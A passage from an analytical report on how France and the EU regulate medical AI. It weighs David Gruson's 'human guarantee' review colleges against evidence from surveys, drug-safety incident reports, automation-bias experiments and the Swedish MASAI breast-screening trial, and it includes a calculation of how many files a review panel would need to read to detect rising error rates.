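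CPME also objected to the speed of the process. The European Parliament published its draft report on 5 February 2026 and gave members until 12 February to propose amendments. CPME preferred clearer guidance, consistent enforcement and help for small companies to broad changes in the law. It got some of what it wanted. The final omnibus keeps a "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data to correct bias, and makers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk category must still register them. But CPME lost on AI literacy, which it considered key to using AI in healthcare.

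The French Senate's view is more mixed. Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *L'omnibus numérique européen*, accepted the delay as necessary for European companies because the standards were late. But they regretted that the Commission had produced no impact study, which made it hard to judge whether the changes were safe. They thought real-world tests of high-risk AI in healthcare could be risky and wanted national authorities to supervise them very strictly. They also wanted makers of medical equipment to build in safety from the design stage.

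France Digitale, which represents 2,000 digital companies, told the senators that its members had not particularly expected new measures beyond the delay and had already started work on complying with the 2024 Act. This is one trade body's account, but it does not suggest that strict rules had brought the industry to a halt. The senators also pointed out that the same rules bind American and Chinese companies. Loosening them to help European firms therefore also helps those competitors, which weakens Gruson's warning about foreign tools.

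The report also cites an open letter of 8 April 2026 from civil society organisations, which comes closest to a consumer's or patient's view. The organisations opposed the plan to let sector-specific laws take priority over the AI Act. They argued that it would remove many products from the Act's direct scope, harm consumer protection and, in health technology, work against patient safety. The omnibus's recitals give them some support, describing the Act as complementing existing product rules, without duplicating them, by covering risks specific to AI such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

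All these positions reflect a concern that if a tool goes into use before thorough testing, its first patients bear the risk. Checks after launch can limit the damage but cannot prevent the first injuries. Gruson would answer that patients are also worse off when they have to wait for a useful tool, and he is right. But this does not settle how much testing is enough, which probably differs between a tool that summarises letters and one that rules out cancer.

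### The HAS–CNIL guide as soft law

The guide that HAS and the CNIL adopted in November 2026 is very close to the soft law Gruson asked for in 2018. It will be particularly useful until August 2028, because hospitals already use AI but most of the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

But the guide is useful largely because it explains binding law, and it would be weak if that law were weak. Gruson argued that soft law could keep up with technology better than parliament, but soft law isn't always quick. This guide came five years after article 17, although HAS's reimbursement grid preceded the law by almost a year.

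Parliament will probably have another chance to act when it next revises the bioethics law. CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse des États Généraux de la Bioéthique 2026* (2026) lists digital technology, AI and health among the ten themes of the national consultation that prepares the revision.

### Where the positions differ

These people and organisations disagree about the conditions for using medical AI, but none of them proposes an outright ban. The Act prohibits particular practices, such as manipulating people subliminally, not diagnosis or treatment in general.

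| | Before sale | Who must prove what | Binding force | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruson | European check, with no extra French authorisation | Makers prove safety for the CE mark; supporters of further rules must show that they are worth the delay | A few legal principles, then recommendations; he later welcomed the AI Act | Repeated technical checks and human guarantee colleges |
| Uzan | Certification or labelling, with guarantees like those for medicines | Makers, who should also disclose which patients' data they used | A fuller law than the 2019 bill | Oversight by HAS, and doctors trained to reject wrong results |
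| CPME | AI Act safeguards stay in force for medical devices | Makers, including those who exempt themselves from the high-risk category | Binding EU law with clearer guidance | Human oversight by trained staff |
| Morin-Desailly and Daniel | Safety by design, with a fixed delay for companies | Makers for their products; the Commission for any loosening of the rules | Binding EU law | Strict national supervision, especially of real-world tests |

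The positions are closest on supervision after launch, which everyone supports in some form, though Gruson has the most detailed plan for it. They differ most on who bears the burden of proof when a rule's effects are unknown. Gruson asks those who want a stricter rule to justify the delay it causes, while the senators ask those who want a looser rule to show that it is safe. Both demands are fair, but neither Gruson nor the Commission supplied the evidence at the time.

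## Evidence from surveys, hospitals and trials

Gruson's argument includes two factual claims that researchers can check: that strict rules push people towards foreign tools, and that human supervision catches a medical AI system's errors. The evidence on foreign tools comes mostly from surveys and incident reports. Randomised trials have studied supervision by doctors and radiologists at work, but not by human guarantee colleges.

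### Why patients ask chatbots

Yophy, writing about a new French survey in December 2026, gives three typical reasons for asking a chatbot about health: an impossible-to-get appointment, a confusing prescription and a worrying symptom. Difficulty getting care encourages the habit, and a chatbot answers within seconds at any hour. Even if France approved every diagnostic tool, people would still turn to chatbots because doctors are scarce, and they would do so for convenience even in towns with plenty of doctors.

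People may also like a chatbot's answers. In his interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, Gruson responded to a study in which ChatGPT answered questions on medical forums more precisely and with more empathy than doctors did. He said that a chatbot only ever imitates empathy, and that human guarantee also assures patients that they will still have a person to talk to. But he accepted that doctors could learn from the study how to speak to patients better.

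To support Gruson's claim with a survey, researchers would have to ask people whether they had first wanted a French tool and what had stopped them from using it. Counting chatbot users alone would not show how much of that use is due to strict rules and how much to long waits for care.

At least one company has kept a health chatbot out of Europe. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect medical records and fitness apps, but excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI listed the excluded countries in its announcement but did not give a reason. Data protection law is a plausible reason, since all of these countries have strict rules on health data, but this is an inference.

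If rules did cause the exclusion, they kept a foreign health tool away from French patients, the opposite of what Gruson predicted. But those patients could still put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, without the health version's extra protections, which kept health conversations separate from other chats and out of model training. Strict rules may therefore have left some people with a less suitable foreign tool, which is a better argument for Gruson than his story about the retinal image.

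### The medicines agency's warning

The French medicines agency (ANSM) warned in *Médicaments et traitements* that an AI system's advice on medicines can be dangerous. What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) counts eight incidents reported in France between 2024 and 2026, one of which put the patient in hospital. In *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses*, Claereboudt (2026) dates the agency's statement to 25 November and attributes most of the incidents to dosing errors. They included overdoses of paracetamol and of migraine drugs, and the true number could be much higher, as Jonniaux (2026) notes in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*.

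Drug-safety specialists were already studying the problem. In August, Barus, de Canecaude, Schiro and colleagues (2026) published *When generative AI goes off the rails*, about adverse drug reactions linked to generative AI. They work at hospital centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne that monitor the side effects of medicines.

Eight reports cannot show how common such accidents are, because a case reaches the agency only if somebody connects the reaction to a chatbot and reports it. Nobody knows, either, how many people asked about a dose and got a correct answer. The reports do establish that the harm is real, which weakens Gruson's 2018 claim that the dangers of AI were only potential.

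The human guarantee college that Gruson proposes reviews files from a hospital or a health district, so it would never see the case of someone who asked a chatbot about paracetamol at home. Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin in 2023 that ChatGPT would have to comply with the AI Act and would face the same penalties as other systems if it departed from human supervision. But no professional is involved when a patient uses a chatbot at home, so it is unclear who would supervise it.

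The warning gives little support to the idea that over-regulation drives people to chatbots. Loupia (2026), in *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*, reports that the agency asks patients to check a chatbot's answers in the medicine's leaflet or with a health professional. The leaflet comes in the box, and a pharmacist can usually answer a dosing question without an appointment. The patients in these cases therefore more likely used a chatbot because it was convenient than because a rule had kept a French tool off the market.

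### Adoption in hospitals under existing rules

Existing rules have not stopped French public hospitals from adopting AI. In July 2025, when the GDPR and the EU's medical device rules already applied, the French hospital federation found that 65% of the 110 public hospitals that answered its survey had AI in use. Hospitals with an AI project may have been more likely to reply, so the national share could be lower. "In use" can mean anything from one scheduling program to a tool that reads every scan. The survey also does not measure how much faster hospitals would have adopted AI without the rules.

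In *Confiance excessive dans les chatbots génératifs, l'indépendance du médecin est-elle en péril*, an opinion piece from Aix-Marseille University, Santiago and Le Coz write that more than half of health professionals already use AI in their daily practice.

Hub France IA's *Résultats enquête nationale sur l’adoption et les cas d’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) looks more directly at obstacles. Hub France IA, an association that promotes AI adoption, ran an open online survey from 10 February to 10 May 2025 with support from the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. Its director, Caroline Chopinaud, writes in the foreword that technical, regulatory and organisational challenges are slowing adoption, and gives integration, access to data and governance as examples. Regulation is therefore one of several obstacles, as is access to data, which Gruson has complained about since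 2018.

The survey cannot settle how much regulation matters. According to its methodology, the answers reflect only the respondents' opinions and do not represent the health sector as a whole. Respondents could include software companies and people who work in animal health as well as doctors and hospital managers. A company seeking a CE mark and a nurse waiting for a login might both complain about "regulation" but mean different things. A better test would track particular tools and record how many months each approval, data request and procurement step took.

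Some doctors are waiting for evidence more than for lighter rules. Frapin reported from a congress in Nantes on 6 October 2026 that the benefits of AI in healthcare remained hard to measure, and that doctors and companies there wanted tools that were useful, evaluated and easy to use. If doctors hesitate because they haven't seen evidence that a tool works, requiring proper testing could speed up adoption.

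### What the colleges have published

Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin in 2023 that about a dozen human guarantee schemes were in place, in dental care, radiology, pathology, laboratory medicine and pharmacy. He also expected AFNOR to adopt a standard that autumn under which designers would set up their own colleges of professionals and patients. He said one of the main lessons from the colleges was that supervision helps professionals adjust their own practice. This effect would be useful if real, because a panel that compares human and AI answers will sometimes find the human wrong.

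But Gruson gave no figures, and there don't seem to be any published outcome data from the colleges. A basic report would include how many files a college read, how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI system, who turned out to be right, and what the hospital changed as a result. Heard and Gruson's proposed observatory could collect this information. Until someone collects it, the case for colleges rests on their design and Gruson's account of them.

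### What a small sample can detect

The design's chance of catching serious errors can at least be calculated. Suppose a college reads 180 random files a year and its reviewers recognise every serious error. If 1% of files contain one, the college has an 84% chance (1 − 0.99^180) of finding at least one that year, but if only 0.1% do, the chance falls to about 16%.

Finding an error is much easier than finding out that a system has got worse. At a 1% error rate, the college should expect to find about two errors a year. By chance it will sometimes find none and sometimes four, so it needs a threshold for raising the alarm. The table shows calculated figures for a threshold of five errors a year, not results from a working college.

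| True rate of serious errors | Errors expected in 180 files | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 16% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 84% | 4% |
| 2% | 3.6 | 97% | 29% |
| 3% | 5.4 | over 99% | 63% |
| 5% | 9 | over 99% | 95% |

If a software update doubled the error rate from 1% to 2%, the college would probably find an error that year, but it would probably have found one without the update too. It would reach its threshold of five errors only 29% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real declines in accuracy but also set off more false alarms. The college would need to read around 1,000 random files to have a good chance of noticing a doubling with few false alarms, and that would take more than five years. It would notice a jump to 5% quite reliably within a year.

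These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If reviewers recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one in a year at the 1% rate would fall from 84% to 59%.

Targeted review makes errors much easier to find. Suppose the college picks files where errors are more likely, such as those where the doctor overruled the software or the patient came back with the same complaint, and 10% of them contain a serious error. A single session of 30 files would then have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But the college can learn little about the overall error rate from these files, and it will look only where it already expects trouble, so it also needs some random files. The random 25% recheck that Gruson described in Ajaccio is far stronger statistically, since it would reach 1,000 files once the hospital had handled 4,000 cases, but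 it takes far more of the doctors' time.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A college reviews past cases, so the first person who could catch an error is the doctor using the tool. Experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often miss them.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got correct recommendations for all six cases, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about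 twice as large.

The trial was small, used a model that is now old, and relied on written cases, so the doctors could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. But it suggests that training alone may not make supervision work, and Gruson relies heavily on training.

An earlier experiment tested something closer to the image-reading tools he usually has in mind. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Although this laboratory test included far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, and some of the cases with wrong suggestions may have been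 harder to grade, experience only partly protected the radiologists from being misled.

AI makes errors less often in practice than in the experiments, which may make the errors harder to catch. Santiago and Le Coz argue that doctors become less vigilant because so many of the AI's answers are reliable. They would give AI an exceptional status and limit when doctors may use it. Patients would lose some of AI's benefit under these limits, but the argument about vigilance fits Gruson's own fear that doctors will become button-pushers.

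### Breast screening in Sweden

Supervised AI can still work well overall. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

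Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, also covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

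This trial is the best evidence for Gruson's general position, because it shows that patients benefited from AI that people supervised. It also supports his point about the harm of delay, since a health system that waits keeps missing some cancers it could have found. But the trial compared two complete ways of working. It did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software, and it had no group in which the software worked alone, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from supervision. It also tested only one system in one country, and radiologists elsewhere may work differently.

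Heard and Gruson wanted to keep the existing second reading in their French breast cancer pathway. Because radiologists' time is scarce, the Swedish trial's result is a reason to test whether every woman needs a second reading. The trial found missed cancers by following the women until their next screening, not by asking a panel to reread old images. A college could similarly check which patients later returned with a fracture or tumour that the software had not flagged.

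### Bibault's objection and Gruson's reply

Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, an oncologist and specialist in medical AI, has objected most bluntly to Gruson's central idea, the human guarantee. The headline of an October 2026 article in What's Up Doc quotes him as saying *« La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution »* ("The human guarantee is not the solution"). The article is about his first novel, *La Garantie Humaine*, which imagines a society controlled by AI.

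A statement about a novel is not evidence against hospital colleges, but the experiments on wrong advice do give reason to doubt one form of human guarantee, in which a doctor sees the software's answer and is supposed to correct it. If the doctor tends to adopt the answer, the signature on the report adds little protection. It may even do harm if the hospital relaxes its other checks because a human is officially in charge.

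Gruson can reply that he never relied on that doctor alone. He warned parliament about this kind of deference in 2018, and his scheme adds a remote second opinion before treatment and a panel review afterwards. This reply holds as long as the extra reviewers are independent. A specialist who sees the software's proposal before looking at the scan is open to the same bias as the first doctor, and so is a panel that reads the AI's diagnosis at the top of each file. Reviewers should therefore record their own answer before seeing the software's. A hospital could test whether this works by slipping files with known errors into the panel's caseload and counting how many errors it finds.
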